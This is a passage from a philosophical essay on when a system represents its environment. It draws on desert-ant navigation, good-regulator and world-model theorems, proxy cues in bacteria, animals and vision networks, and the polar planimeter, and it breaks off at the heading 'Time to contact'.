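The desert ant *Cataglyphis* searches for food along a winding path, then runs nearly straight back to its nest, a tiny hole in the desert floor. According to Sommer and Wehner (2003), in *The ant's estimation of distance travelled*, it does this by path integration, continually updating the nest's direction and distance as it walks.

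We can treat the ant's path as a chain of short straight segments. A segment of length d, at an angle θ from due east, takes the ant d cos θ metres east and d sin θ metres north. Adding these up over all the segments gives two running totals:

x = Σ d cos θ, y = Σ d sin θ.

The nest is then √(x² + y²) metres away, in the direction opposite to the totals. If an ant goes 9 metres east, 8 metres north and 3 metres back west, its totals are 6 and 8. It has walked 20 metres, but the nest is only 10 metres away. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* notes that real ants do this sum approximately. They get their directions from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

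Myhill and Nerode's reasoning explains why the ant must store something like this and why it needn't store more. Two outings that end at the same spot relative to the nest require the same journey home, so the ant can forget which route it took. If they end at different spots, the journeys home differ, so the outings must leave the ant in different states unless it has landmarks or other cues to go by.

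In 2006, biologists from Ulm and Zürich tested the idea that the ant measures distance by its strides. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a metal channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they caught the ants, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others down to stumps. They then put each ant in a parallel channel and noted where it stopped running home and began to search for the nest. In groups of 25, the median distance was 10.2 metres for ants with unaltered legs, 15.3 metres for ants on stilts and 5.75 metres for ants on stumps.

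The biologists put the altered ants back in the nest and tested them again when they next came to the feeder. This time the ants had walked out on the same legs they used to walk home. Those on stilts began to search at 10.55 metres and those on stumps at 10.25, about where normal ants do. So the operation hadn't damaged their ability to measure distance. In the first test, they had measured the way out with one stride length and the way back with another.

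The results fit a stride measure better for ants on stumps than for ants on stilts. Ants on stumps took strides about a third shorter than normal, and the amount by which they undershot didn't differ significantly from what that predicts. Stilts lengthened the strides by only about 14%, but the ants overshot by half. The biologists explained the difference by assuming that ants on stilts might run at 0.48 metres per second, which seems a generous correction, since the ones they tested averaged 0.29. The experiment is strong evidence that ants measure distance through their legs, but weaker evidence for any exact formula. A follow-up, *The desert ant odometer* (2007), describes a mechanism that also uses stride length and walking speed, so "step counter" is only a loose name for it.

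The second channel ran alongside the first, so it contained no nest. Even the ants with normal legs ran about 10 metres and then started looking for the entrance.

### Why the ant and not the bacterium?

Dupre counts insect navigation among the clearest cases of representation, and many people share his intuition. But the ant and the bacterium both store and act on a quantity that encodes something about the past, so we need a reason for treating them differently.

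Dupre's reason is that the bacterium's movements depend strictly on the chemicals acting on its receptors over short time scales. But at the same concentration the bacterium may run or tumble, depending on what happened a few seconds earlier. That looks like the mismatch between stimulus and behaviour that he takes as a sign of representation. He can avoid this result by counting four seconds of chemicals as a single stimulus, but then we could also count the ant's whole outing as one, made up of strides and skylight, with the vector sum as the law linking it to the run home. At the speed of the normal ants in the experiment, 10 metres takes about 32 seconds, and it would be odd if representation began somewhere between four and 32 seconds.

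The possibility of error doesn't distinguish the bacteria from the ants either. Macnab and Koshland's bacteria swam smoothly, as they would up a gradient, even though there was no gradient. This is at least similar to an ant on stilts searching for its nest in the wrong place.

A better guide is how each organism uses the stored quantity. The bacterium's methylation level only shifts its rate of tumbling from moment to moment. The ant retains the stored distance and direction while it does other things at the feeder, and in the experiment it retained them while people caught it and glued bristles to its legs. It then uses them to set a course and to determine where to stop running and start searching. Because the two quantities combine roughly as distances and directions do in geometry, the ant can go home along a line it has never walked.

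The searching is especially hard to explain without mentioning the nest. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* points out that small errors in the compass or the distance gauge add up, so the place where the ant's stored vector runs out may be some way from the real entrance. An ant that reaches this place and finds nothing paces back and forth around it. This makes sense if the vector stands in for the nest's position and is sometimes wrong.

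A critic can still describe the ant as a counter that runs down to zero and then switches on a search routine. This description is true but leaves out why the routine is useful where it starts. The distinction between the two organisms therefore rests on real differences of degree, and a creature halfway between them would have no clear classification. The way biologists talk won't settle the matter. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Wentworth remarks that biologists always describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world, while their own models of it are simple dynamical ones.

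### Must a competent system contain a model?

Some theorists have tried to prove a much stronger claim, that any system that does well enough must contain a model of its surroundings. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

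For Conant and Ashby, a regulator keeps an outcome steady against disturbances. They measure its success by the outcome's entropy, or how unpredictable it is. If the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, with different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always taking the action whose outcome is already more common. So the best regulators vary their actions in a given state only when this doesn't affect the outcome, and the simplest of them always takes the same action in that state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its action depends only on the state of the system.

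This is a very thin notion of a model. Suppose a man keeps his umbrella dry by leaving it at home whatever the weather. The outcome is perfectly predictable, and his action is a constant function of the weather, so by Conant and Ashby's definition he is a model of the weather. They also concede that regulators that aren't models might do just as well, though they would be unnecessarily complex, so the "every" in their title is too strong.

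Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the theorem's original proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. For a creature with only local detectors, that knowledge is what needs explaining. He then looks for conditions under which a regulator would have to build a model. For example, a mountain guide might read the forecast in the evening and learn only in the morning which of many routes her clients want. To decide well whichever route they name, she has to remember everything in the forecast that bears on any of the routes. If remembering takes effort, she should keep nothing else.

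Suppose someone sees a weather forecast and must later choose how to carry out a task she doesn't yet know. Wentworth proves that, if the possible tasks are varied enough, the least she can store is equivalent to the probabilities of the different kinds of weather, given the forecast. The reasoning resembles Myhill and Nerode's, since she needs to remember two forecasts differently only if some later task would call for different choices. But the result assumes that she chooses optimally and stores as little as possible, and few real creatures do either exactly.

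Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that whenever a system succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret its states as beliefs about its environment, which the system updates as input comes in. This covers a great many systems, but the observer attributes the beliefs, different observers may attribute different ones, and the beliefs may be trivial. For example, it might be enough to attribute to the man with the umbrella the belief that the weather could be anything.

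### What "contain" means in a recent theorem

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid some of these weaknesses in *General agents contain world models*. By a world model they mean a good approximation to the probabilities that each action will lead from one state of the environment to another. They prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent would pursue various goals can work out such a model without looking inside the agent.

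Suppose a door latch opens on seven tries out of ten, and we offer a robot a choice between two goals. The first is for the latch to open at most r times in ten tries, and the second is for it to open more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one goal. When r is 6, the second goal is more likely to succeed, by 65% to 35%. When r is 7, the first is more likely, by 62% to 38%. A robot that chooses well will switch from the second goal to the first when r reaches 7, and from the switch we can infer that the latch opens about seven times in ten. We can do the same for every other action and state.

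The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent at goals made up of as many as n steps, succeeding at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in our estimate is then at most

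√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the latch, the bound is about 0.07 when goals have up to 101 steps and the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best agent. The bound shrinks as the goals get longer.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The average error still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

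The length of the goals matters. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action can be optimal even when nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from their behaviour.

"Contain" here means that the agent's policy, its whole set of dispositions to act, determines the model. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown what the agent knows or that it uses the model, for instance to plan. In the terms of the three questions, a capable agent must encode the probabilities but needn't represent them. The encoding is also spread across everything the agent would do if we gave it other goals, so it needn't be held in a single state like the ant's vector.

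Other researchers sometimes cite the result as showing more than this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a language model trained to simulate environments for other agents, cites it as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. That is fair if "world model" means what Richens and colleagues mean by it. But the theorem implies that any sufficiently general agent already has the information in its policy, so it doesn't follow that an agent needs a separate component to simulate the world.

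The assumption of full observation matters more for the problem of non-local properties. If one of the environment's states is that the shirt is crumpled, an agent that fully observes the state already has the information that Ruth has to infer from the light.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random, provided they are more than half as successful as the best possible agent. His theorem holds even if every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. He finds this counterintuitive and attributes it to how the theorem states the goals. Because the goals refer to the real states, an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has, and it must be sensitive to the real probabilities to choose well between two goals. If we state the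 goals in terms of what the agent observes, Cifuentes points out, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

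## Proxies: responding to something local that usually goes with the property

An agent can do well without knowing the underlying world if what it observes usually goes with what matters there. Suppose a courier delivers parcels on a street where half the households are out at any time. She can't see from the pavement whether anyone is home, so she rings only where there is a car in the drive. The car is her proxy for someone being home, just as the glow of the paper is the ticket machine's proxy for forgery.

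She needn't have worked this out. If she began by ringing at random, and people mostly answered at the houses with cars, she could have picked up the habit without noticing. Natural selection can produce the same kind of habit in creatures that learn nothing. Either way, the correlation explains why the habit exists and why it is useful, but on a given morning only the car affects whether she rings.

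Suppose the presence of a car matches whether someone is home at 95 per cent of houses. Among 1,000 houses, there might be 475 with a car and someone home, 475 with neither, 25 with a car and nobody home, and 25 with someone home and no car. She judges 950 of them correctly. Then a tram line opens, people start leaving their cars behind when they go out, and the presence of a car is no longer related to whether anyone is home. If half the drives still have a car and half the houses still have someone home, each combination now occurs at about 250 houses. She is now right about roughly 500, the same as if she tossed a coin, although her method hasn't changed.

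Her record before the tram couldn't have revealed this, because a colleague who listens at the door, and who is wrong at 5 per cent of houses for reasons unconnected with cars, would also have scored 950. At the 50 houses where the car and the household don't match, she is always wrong, while he is right at 47 or 48. So to find out whether someone relies on a proxy, we need to vary the cue independently of the property, or set the two against each other, and see which one the responses follow. We can call this the decorrelation test. Passing it rules out only the cue that we varied, so the colleague may still be relying on a different proxy, such as the sound of a radio.

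### Swimming north to get away from oxygen

Dretske gives a much-discussed example from biology. Some marine bacteria thrive only where there is no oxygen, and they swim along the earth's magnetic field, which may keep them out of the oxygen-rich water near the surface (Feser 2010). They contain chains of magnetic iron minerals that work like compass needles, according to *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), a report from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that swims north also swims down. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere swim south, which also takes them down.

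The direction in which the water has less oxygen is a non-local property, because it depends on water that the bacterium hasn't reached. The direction of the magnetic field is local, and the field and the oxygen don't affect each other. A northern bacterium released in southern waters should therefore swim up towards the oxygen, even though its magnets work normally.

Unlike the bacteria in the example, real bacteria also respond to oxygen, since in the laboratory they swim north when the oxygen around them is high. The magnetic field mainly reduces their search from every direction to up and down a line. WHOI also reports a bacterium from New England, nicknamed the barbell, that swims south, unlike its neighbours. Either swimming south is useful to it in some way that the usual explanation misses, or biologists have to revise their explanation of what the magnets are for.

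Philosophers have mostly used the example to ask what the magnets represent. Many hold that a state's content depends at least partly on its function, an approach surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. But the magnets' function could be to point north or to point away from oxygen. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* contrasts these two readings. If we look at what turns the magnets, as Dretske's account suggests, they seem to indicate north, though it is unclear how that would help a bacterium. If we follow Ruth Millikan and look at what the magnets do for the organism, their content is roughly "this way is away from the oxygen."

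*Seeing Past Causes*, a thesis, treats this as a general choice between two views. On the first, a state is about whatever it has the function of being caused by, which here is the field. On the second, it is about whatever it has the function of varying with, which could be the oxygen. The thesis defends the second view, arguing partly that causes alone can't fully explain behaviour. On the first view, the bacterium released in southern waters has accurate magnets and is merely unlucky, but on the second its magnets are wrong about the oxygen. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, counts this indeterminacy among the most prominent objections to theories that explain content in natural terms.

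No experiment on the bacterium seems able to settle the matter, since it would swim the same way on either view. Both views also rest on the doubtful assumption that the magnets represent something. The field turns the chain of magnets, which turns the cell, so the magnets may merely link cause to effect, like the firing pin of a gun.

### The larger circle, or the twenty-centimetre one

An absolute value can serve as a proxy for a relation. Suppose an animal gets food for choosing a circle 10 centimetres across and nothing for choosing one of 5 centimetres. Once it chooses correctly, it may have learned either "choose the larger" or "choose 10 centimetres". To find out which, we offer it circles of 10 and 20 centimetres. In most trials animals choose the 20-centimetre circle, which they have never seen, over the one that brought them food. Psychologists call this transposition. Wolfgang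 Köhler found it in hens trained to choose between two shades of grey, and took it to show that animals respond to the relation itself.

In 1937 the American psychologist Kenneth Spence showed how the same result could come from absolute values alone. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Kenneth Wartinbee Spence* (2024), he derived transposition from gradients of excitation and inhibition. Rewarding the 10-centimetre circle gives the animal a tendency to approach that size, which spreads to similar sizes and weakens as the difference in size grows. Not rewarding the 5-centimetre circle creates a tendency to avoid that size, which spreads in the same way. The animal's readiness to approach any circle is its tendency to approach that size minus its tendency to avoid it.

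In an invented example, the tendency to approach has a strength of 100 for a size of 10 centimetres, 90 for half or double that size, 50 for four times that size and 15 for eight times. The tendency to avoid follows the same curve, but it peaks at 5 centimetres and is four-fifths as strong.

| Circle | Approach | Avoidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (never rewarded) | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 10 cm (rewarded) | 100 | 72 | 28 |
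| 20 cm | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| 40 cm | 50 | 12 | 38 |
| 80 cm | 15 | 0 | 15 |

With the original pair, the animal chooses the 10-centimetre circle over the 5-centimetre one, because its attraction is 28 against 10. Between 10 and 20, it chooses the 20, by 50 to 28. The most attractive circle is no longer the one it learned to choose, because at 20 centimetres the tendency to approach is only a little weaker and the tendency to avoid is much weaker. Psychologists call this peak shift. An animal like this transposes without responding to the relation "larger".

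The two theories make different predictions for sizes farther from those used in training. If the choice is between circles of 20 and 40 centimetres, an animal that has learned "choose the larger" should take the 40, but according to the table, Spence's animal should take the 20.

*Size is relative*, a study of wild hummingbirds, used the same reasoning. The birds learned which of two artificial flowers, differing only in size, contained the reward. In later tests, they chose the flower of the right relative size 70 per cent of the time, and the pattern of choices did not match what peak shift predicts. This is good evidence against Spence's account of these birds, although the other 30 per cent of choices may have depended on something besides the relation. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* points out that animals can often learn both absolute and relative values in such tasks,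 so researchers have to work out how much an animal relies on each.

Making the same stimulus right in one trial and wrong in the next does not show that an animal is responding to a relation. If the task is to choose the lighter of two shades, grey is right when it appears with black and wrong when it appears with white. But an animal that has come to like white best, grey next and black least will get every trial right by acting on the stronger of two absolute preferences. A better test uses shades the animal has never seen.

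Even the behavior of Spence's animal depends on a relation, however. The animal approaches whichever circle excites it more, so something in it varies with which excitation is larger. Spence's theory doesn't require the animal to represent "larger", but its tendencies to approach the two circles must still compete.

### Pigeons and the variety in a display

"Same" and "different" look harder to replace with a proxy, since any two things can be the same or different. In *Entropy Detection by Pigeons*, Young and Wasserman (1997) found that pigeons could apparently learn the distinction, but then found reason to doubt that they had.

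In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman describe training four pigeons to tell "same" displays from "different" ones. They divided 32 computer icons into two sets of 16. Each display had 16 icons scattered over a grid of 25 places. In a "same" display, all 16 were copies of one icon, and in a "different" display no icon appeared twice. The pigeons got food for pecking one coloured button at "same" displays and another at "different" ones. After 4,800 trials they were right 93 per cent of the time. With icons they had never seen, they were right 79 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, so they hadn't just memorised pictures.

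The next displays were mixtures, such as two icons with eight copies of each. The pigeons pecked the "different" button more often as the display became more varied, even though every mixture is different if "different" means "not all the same". In a final experiment, every display contained four kinds of icon, in proportions from 13-1-1-1 to 4-4-4-4. The pigeons still responded to how evenly the display was divided among the four kinds, so they weren't counting kinds.

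Entropy is the measure of variety that best fits these results. If a proportion p of the icons are of a given kind, that kind contributes −p log₂ p, and the entropy is the sum over all the kinds. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different ones have an entropy of 16 × (1/16) × 4 = 4. The 13-1-1-1 display has an entropy of about 1, and the 4-4-4-4 display has an entropy of 2. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination*, entropy accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the pigeons' responses between kinds of display, compared with 70 per cent for the number of kinds of icon.

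This account makes the odd prediction that a pigeon trained to tell an entropy of 0 from one of 4 should treat two different icons as "same", because their entropy is 1, which is closer to 0 than to 4. Young, Wasserman and Garner, in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, trained pigeons on displays of 16 icons and then tested them on smaller ones. The birds consistently called two different icons "same". The icons plainly differed, but the display lacked the variety that had gone with difference in training.

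These pigeons failed a decorrelation test for "different", but other pigeons might pass. In *Two-item same–different concept learning in pigeons*, Blaisdell and Cook successfully trained six birds with only two items, using plain colours and shapes. In *Avian Visual Cognition*, Young and Wasserman themselves allow that birds in another laboratory's task, where the difference in entropy was even smaller, may have learned a different rule based on spotting the odd item out. What a pigeon responds to seems to depend on what its training rewards.

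Entropy is also an unusual proxy because it isn't local. No single icon has it, and a pigeon can't tell how varied a display is unless something in the pigeon registers which icons match. The experiments replace one property of the whole display with another, and they leave open how the bird detects either from the light on its retina. The pigeons may be using a simpler cue, such as how regular the pattern looks, but nobody will have explained their success by a local property until someone finds that cue.

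### A cat with an elephant's skin

Researchers know most about the cues that artificial vision systems use. These systems have usually been tested on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The first to do well on it were convolutional networks, which apply small learned filters across an image and combine the results over many layers. Many researchers assumed that these networks recognised a car by building up its shape from edges and wheels.

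Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that scored each small patch of a photograph separately for every category. It then averaged the scores without regard to where the patches were, so it couldn't use their arrangement. The network was much like one of Minsky and Papert's perceptrons with small detectors, except that it could learn what to look for in a patch. On images 224 pixels across, the right category was among its five best guesses for 87.6 per cent of photographs with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5 per cent with patches of 17 by 17.

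One of the ImageNet categories is the tench, a large freshwater fish. The network often identified it by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold a tench up to the camera. Fingers are an excellent proxy for tench in ImageNet, but they wouldn't help the network identify a tench in a pond.

A network that can use the whole image may still rely more on local texture than on overall shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using software that redraws one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was only 22.1 per cent.

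The experimenters then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer correlated with category in the training images. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right answer among its five best guesses for 92.9 per cent of ordinary images but only 16.4 per cent of repainted ones. The same architecture trained on the repainted images reached 79 per cent on them, so they still contained enough information to identify the category. When shape and texture indicated different categories, this second network chose the one that matched the shape in 81 per cent of cases, so the training images had determined which cue it used.

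For some years people cited this work as showing that convolutional networks recognise objects by texture and humans by shape. Recent studies have cast doubt on the method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the hybrid pictures are hard for anyone to recognise. When convolutional networks could answer with any category, they chose the one matching the shape in 4 per cent of cases and the one matching the texture in 21 per cent. The usual score hides this because it is a ratio, so a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80 and 20. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that removing the texture from the background raises a network's shape score, although neither the shape nor the network has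 changed.

A conflict between cues also shows only which one a system follows when they disagree. The courier might trust a lit window over a car in that case, yet rely on cars all summer because nobody has the lights on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept 83 per cent when they cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up the contours of the parts, it kept 28 per cent, while people kept 76. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

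If that is right, Geirhos and colleagues named the wrong proxy, but the older networks still relied on something local. Newer training methods reduce this reliance. The same architecture trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the six-by-six grid. Researchers have also become more careful about what they claim. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which trains networks to attend to edges, describes its result only as a shift of preference towards shape.

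Burgert and colleagues' finding seems hard to reconcile with Brendel and Bethge's. The pieces of a six-by-six grid are about 37 pixels across, larger than the patches from which the patch-based network did well, yet shuffling them ruined the ordinary network's performance. The tests differ in other ways, and cutting up a picture creates false edges, but part of the explanation may be that a system need not use a cue that is good enough for the task. We can show that a proxy would suffice by building a system that uses nothing else, but to show that a given system relies on the proxy, we have to interfere with it and see how that system responds.

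### "Same" and "different" in vision networks

Cues such as texture and fingers don't help a system judge whether two objects are the same if the objects keep changing. Convolutional networks were bad at this task for a long time. They could learn it for one family of shapes and then fail on another, which suggests that they had learned some regularity that correlated with sameness in the training shapes.

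*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal processing of vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and pass information between them at each layer. The best models had been pretrained on very large collections of images. After further training on pictures of two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, these models were at least 97 per cent accurate at judging whether the objects in new pictures matched.

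In the early layers, information moved mainly between patches of the same object. From about the sixth layer, it moved mainly between objects or to the background. The researchers found that the early layers encoded colour and shape separately. By replacing an object's encoded colour with that of an object in another picture, they could change the network's answer about whether the objects matched.

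They then gave both objects the same made-up encoding, for a colour that no object had. The network should still answer "same", although the encoding was new to it. It often did when they had made the encoding by adding two familiar ones together, sometimes when they had blended two, and never when they had used random numbers. So the comparison extended beyond a memorised list of pairs, but only to encodings fairly close to the familiar ones.

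In a harder task, the network saw four objects in two pairs and had to classify whether both pairs stood in the same relation. Two red squares and two blue stars count as alike, since each pair matches. The network must work out whether each pair matches and then compare the results. A probe could read from the network's activity whether each pair matched. When Lepori and colleagues added the pattern for "different" to the fifth-layer activity for a matching pair, the network treated the pair as different. Adding the pattern for "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect. In later layers the probe worked as well as before, but adding the pattern no longer changed the answer, so the activity there still encoded the relation but the network did not use it, at least in that form.

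The state at the fifth layer arguably represents sameness. It is the same for squares and stars, the network uses it in place of the pairs, and after the intervention it was wrong about the pair the network had been shown. Not every network develops such a state. A transformer with no earlier training stayed at chance on the four-object task until the researchers added training terms that pushed it towards separate encodings and the two stages. It then reached 94 per cent on familiar combinations of shape and colour but only 77 per cent on new ones.

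Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, got ordinary convolutional networks to generalise by changing only how they learned. They used ten types of shape, such as arrows and irregular polygons. With standard training on all ten, the networks mostly stayed at chance. Meta-learning instead finds a starting state from which a network can learn any one type from a few examples. They meta-trained a network with six convolutional layers on nine types and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each type in turn. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on seven of the ten types and did less well on the other three.

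Because the tenth type never appeared in training, a regularity found only in the other nine couldn't explain the success. A regularity common to all ten still could, just as variety explained the pigeons' success. Gupta and colleagues also found one odd success with standard training. A network with only two convolutional layers scored 99 per cent on one type of shape while failing on most others. They suggest the straight, right-angled lines in those shapes made the task easy for a shallow network.

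### Is a proxy user sensitive to the property?

When a householder on the courier's street goes out, he takes the car. So if he had stayed in this morning, the car would have been there and the courier would have rung. Across ordinary mornings before the tram, whether she rings depends on whether he is home. That dependence is what sensitivity requires, so she is sensitive to whether he is home by way of the car.

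The bacterium's case is weaker. If someone pumped the oxygen out of the surface water and into the depths, the magnetic field would not change and the bacterium would still swim down. It does respond differently depending on whether the better water is ahead or behind, since it turns round if we point it upwards, but only while the layers of water are in their usual order. The courier's proxy changes when the property does, because people drive their cars, whereas the bacterium's proxy and its target just happen to coincide in each hemisphere.

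A system can be sensitive to a property even if it uses a proxy to detect it. The people who called the elephant-skinned animal a cat were going by its shape, which is also a proxy, since a china figurine can have the same shape. Whether something is a cat depends on its ancestry and its insides, which people can't see by looking at it, so if using a proxy ruled out sensitivity, nobody would be sensitive to cats.

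### Many cues at once

The philosopher Kim Sterelny distinguishes creatures that detect a feature of their surroundings by a single cue from those that track it robustly, using several cues. Relying on a single cue takes few resources, but the cue is easy to fake, which is a problem for an animal whose prey and predators gain by deceiving it.

Suppose the courier goes by the majority of three cues, the car, the lights and the sound of voices, each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. All three are right with a probability of 0.95³, about 0.857, and exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, about 0.135, so she is right 99.3 per cent of the time. When the tram makes the car useless as a cue, so that it is right only half the time, the other two cues still keep her success rate at 95 per cent. The extra cues help much less if they fail together, for instance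 because a family leaves the lights and the radio on when it goes on holiday.

Someone who reaches the same verdict by all these routes seems to respond to the household rather than to cars, lights or voices. The same consideration favoured Ruth's state about the crumpled shirt over an endless list of patterns. It also helps with the indeterminacy in the case of the bacterium's magnets. If a state has many causes with little in common except that they go with someone's being home, then it is most naturally about someone's being home, if it is about anything.

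If a state represents something, its having several cues is some evidence about what it represents, but weak evidence that it represents anything at all. We could fit the ticket machine with sensors for the paper's glow, the ink's magnetism and the note's thickness, and wire them so that any two will trip the lever. The machine would catch many more forgeries, but the wiring would still only join a cause to an effect, as it did with the original photocell.

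Burge instead looks for the boundary in perceptual constancies. A perceiver has a constancy for a property if it can pick out the property as the same while its sensory stimulation varies. For example, the two coffee cups that project the same image might be 10 centimetres tall at one metre away and 20 centimetres tall at two metres. To tell them apart, the visual system has to combine the angle each cup takes up with an estimate of its distance, since height is roughly the product of the two. This goes beyond adding up proxies, because if cups of every size stand at every distance, distance alone is no guide to a cup's height and angle alone is a poor one.

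Constancy is a better sign of representation than a good proxy, because the result tracks something outside the body that no single cue tracks. Requiring constancy also excludes *E. coli*, which responds only to changes at its own surface. But a surveyor's instrument that calculates a wall's height from its distance and the angle it spans also has size constancy. The number on the display represents the height to the surveyor, who uses it to order scaffolding, but nothing inside the instrument uses it. Burge can reply that he is describing perception in whole creatures, which have needs and act on what they perceive, but then constancy alone isn't enough for representation.

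## Devices and stimulus patterns that deliver a relation directly

A polar planimeter measures the area of a shape without first measuring quantities that it must then multiply, as a surveyor's instrument does with a distance and an angle. *On the possibility of "smart" perceptual mechanisms* (Runeson, 1977) offers the planimeter as a model of how perception might work. If Runeson is right, a creature could respond to a relation without working it out from the things related, and perhaps without representing anything.

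According to *Theory of Polar-Planimeters*, J. Amsler invented the polar planimeter around 1850, and engineers used it until the 1980s, for instance to calculate the capacity of reservoirs. The user traces the outline of a shape, such as a lake on a map, and reads its area off a dial. An earlier planimeter, described in the Oughtred Society's *A Treatise on Planimeters*, had a wheel that turned at a rate proportional to both the pointer's height on the page and its sideways speed. In effect it added up thin upright strips of the shape, whereas Amsler's design doesn't use height or width.

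A polar planimeter has two rods joined by a hinge. The far end of one rod, called the pole, stays fixed to the table. The other rod, called the arm, has a pointer at its far end for tracing the outline. A small wheel on the arm rests on the paper. Its axle is parallel to the arm, so the wheel rolls when the arm moves sideways and skids when the arm moves lengthwise.

If a 20-centimetre arm slides 1 centimetre sideways, it sweeps over 20 square centimetres and the wheel rolls 1 centimetre. If the arm slides lengthwise, it sweeps over no area and the wheel doesn't roll. In both cases, the area swept equals the arm's length times the roll. Turning the arm about the hinge also sweeps over area and may roll the wheel, in a different proportion, but both amounts depend only on the angle turned. As long as the pole is outside the lake, the arm turns equally far in each direction by the time the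 pointer returns to its starting point, so the effects of turning cancel.

Sweeps in one direction count as positive and sweeps in the other as negative. While the pointer follows the far shore, the arm sweeps over the lake and the land on the near side of it. While the pointer follows the near shore, the arm sweeps back over the land only. The hinge just moves back and forth along an arc, so the land cancels out and the lake remains:

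area = arm length × net roll of the wheel.

If a planimeter's arm is 20 centimetres long and its wheel's net roll is 5 centimetres, the area is 100 square centimetres. The shape might be a 10-centimetre square or a strip 4 centimetres wide and 25 long. The net roll is the same for both, and the planimeter never measures their sides. Whistler Alley's *The Planimeter* adds that the length of the rod attached to the pole doesn't affect the result.

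Runeson called instruments like this "smart". He explains, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Runeson on rote versus smart mechanisms* (2010), that they have a few specialised parts and exploit the peculiarities of a single type of task. The disadvantage is that each new problem requires a new invention. For example, a planimeter can't measure the length of the lake's shore.

Another blog post, *Planimeter perception* (2015), objects that we can still ask how a smart mechanism works. The planimeter keeps a running total, much like the desert ant's. Its wheel adds up small sideways movements, and if the engineer stops halfway round, the dial doesn't show the area of half the lake. So the planimeter registers area "directly" only in the sense that it doesn't calculate it from separate measurements of length and width.

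The planimeter can also give a badly wrong reading. Suppose the rod attached to the pole is 15 centimetres long, the wheel is at the hinge, and someone traces a circle of radius 25 centimetres around the pole. The rods then stay at right angles, so the wheel skids without turning and the dial reads zero, although the circle's area is about 1,960 square centimetres. Users who put the pole inside a shape have to add a constant to the reading. Like the other systems described so far, the planimeter is sensitive to area only within a certain range of situations.

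### Gibson's patterns in the light

Runeson's proposal belongs to a tradition that the American psychologist James Gibson began. Gibson described the visual stimulus as a pattern of light spread over space and time, which changes in regular ways as the observer moves. He thought his colleagues were wrong to describe it as the intensity of light at each point on the retina at one instant. Because those intensities give very little information about the surroundings, his colleagues had concluded that memory and inference must supply the rest.

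When someone walks towards a door, the images of the things around it stream outwards from the point she is heading for. The pattern of movement across the whole image shows where she is going, though no single patch does. In 1973 the psychologists Lishman and Lee had people walk forward in a room whose walls and ceiling moved forward faster than they did. The images therefore streamed inwards, and the walkers reported moving backward.

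Gibson held that such patterns specify the layout of the surroundings, meaning that each pattern corresponds to one layout. He also held that they specify "affordances", the opportunities for action that things offer an animal. Firm ground affords walking, and a hole affords shelter to an animal small enough to fit in it. Affordances are relational, because the same hole offers no shelter to a cow. According to Mace, a psychologist in this tradition, the theory is that people perceive their environment directly, without images or representations in between.

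### Time to contact

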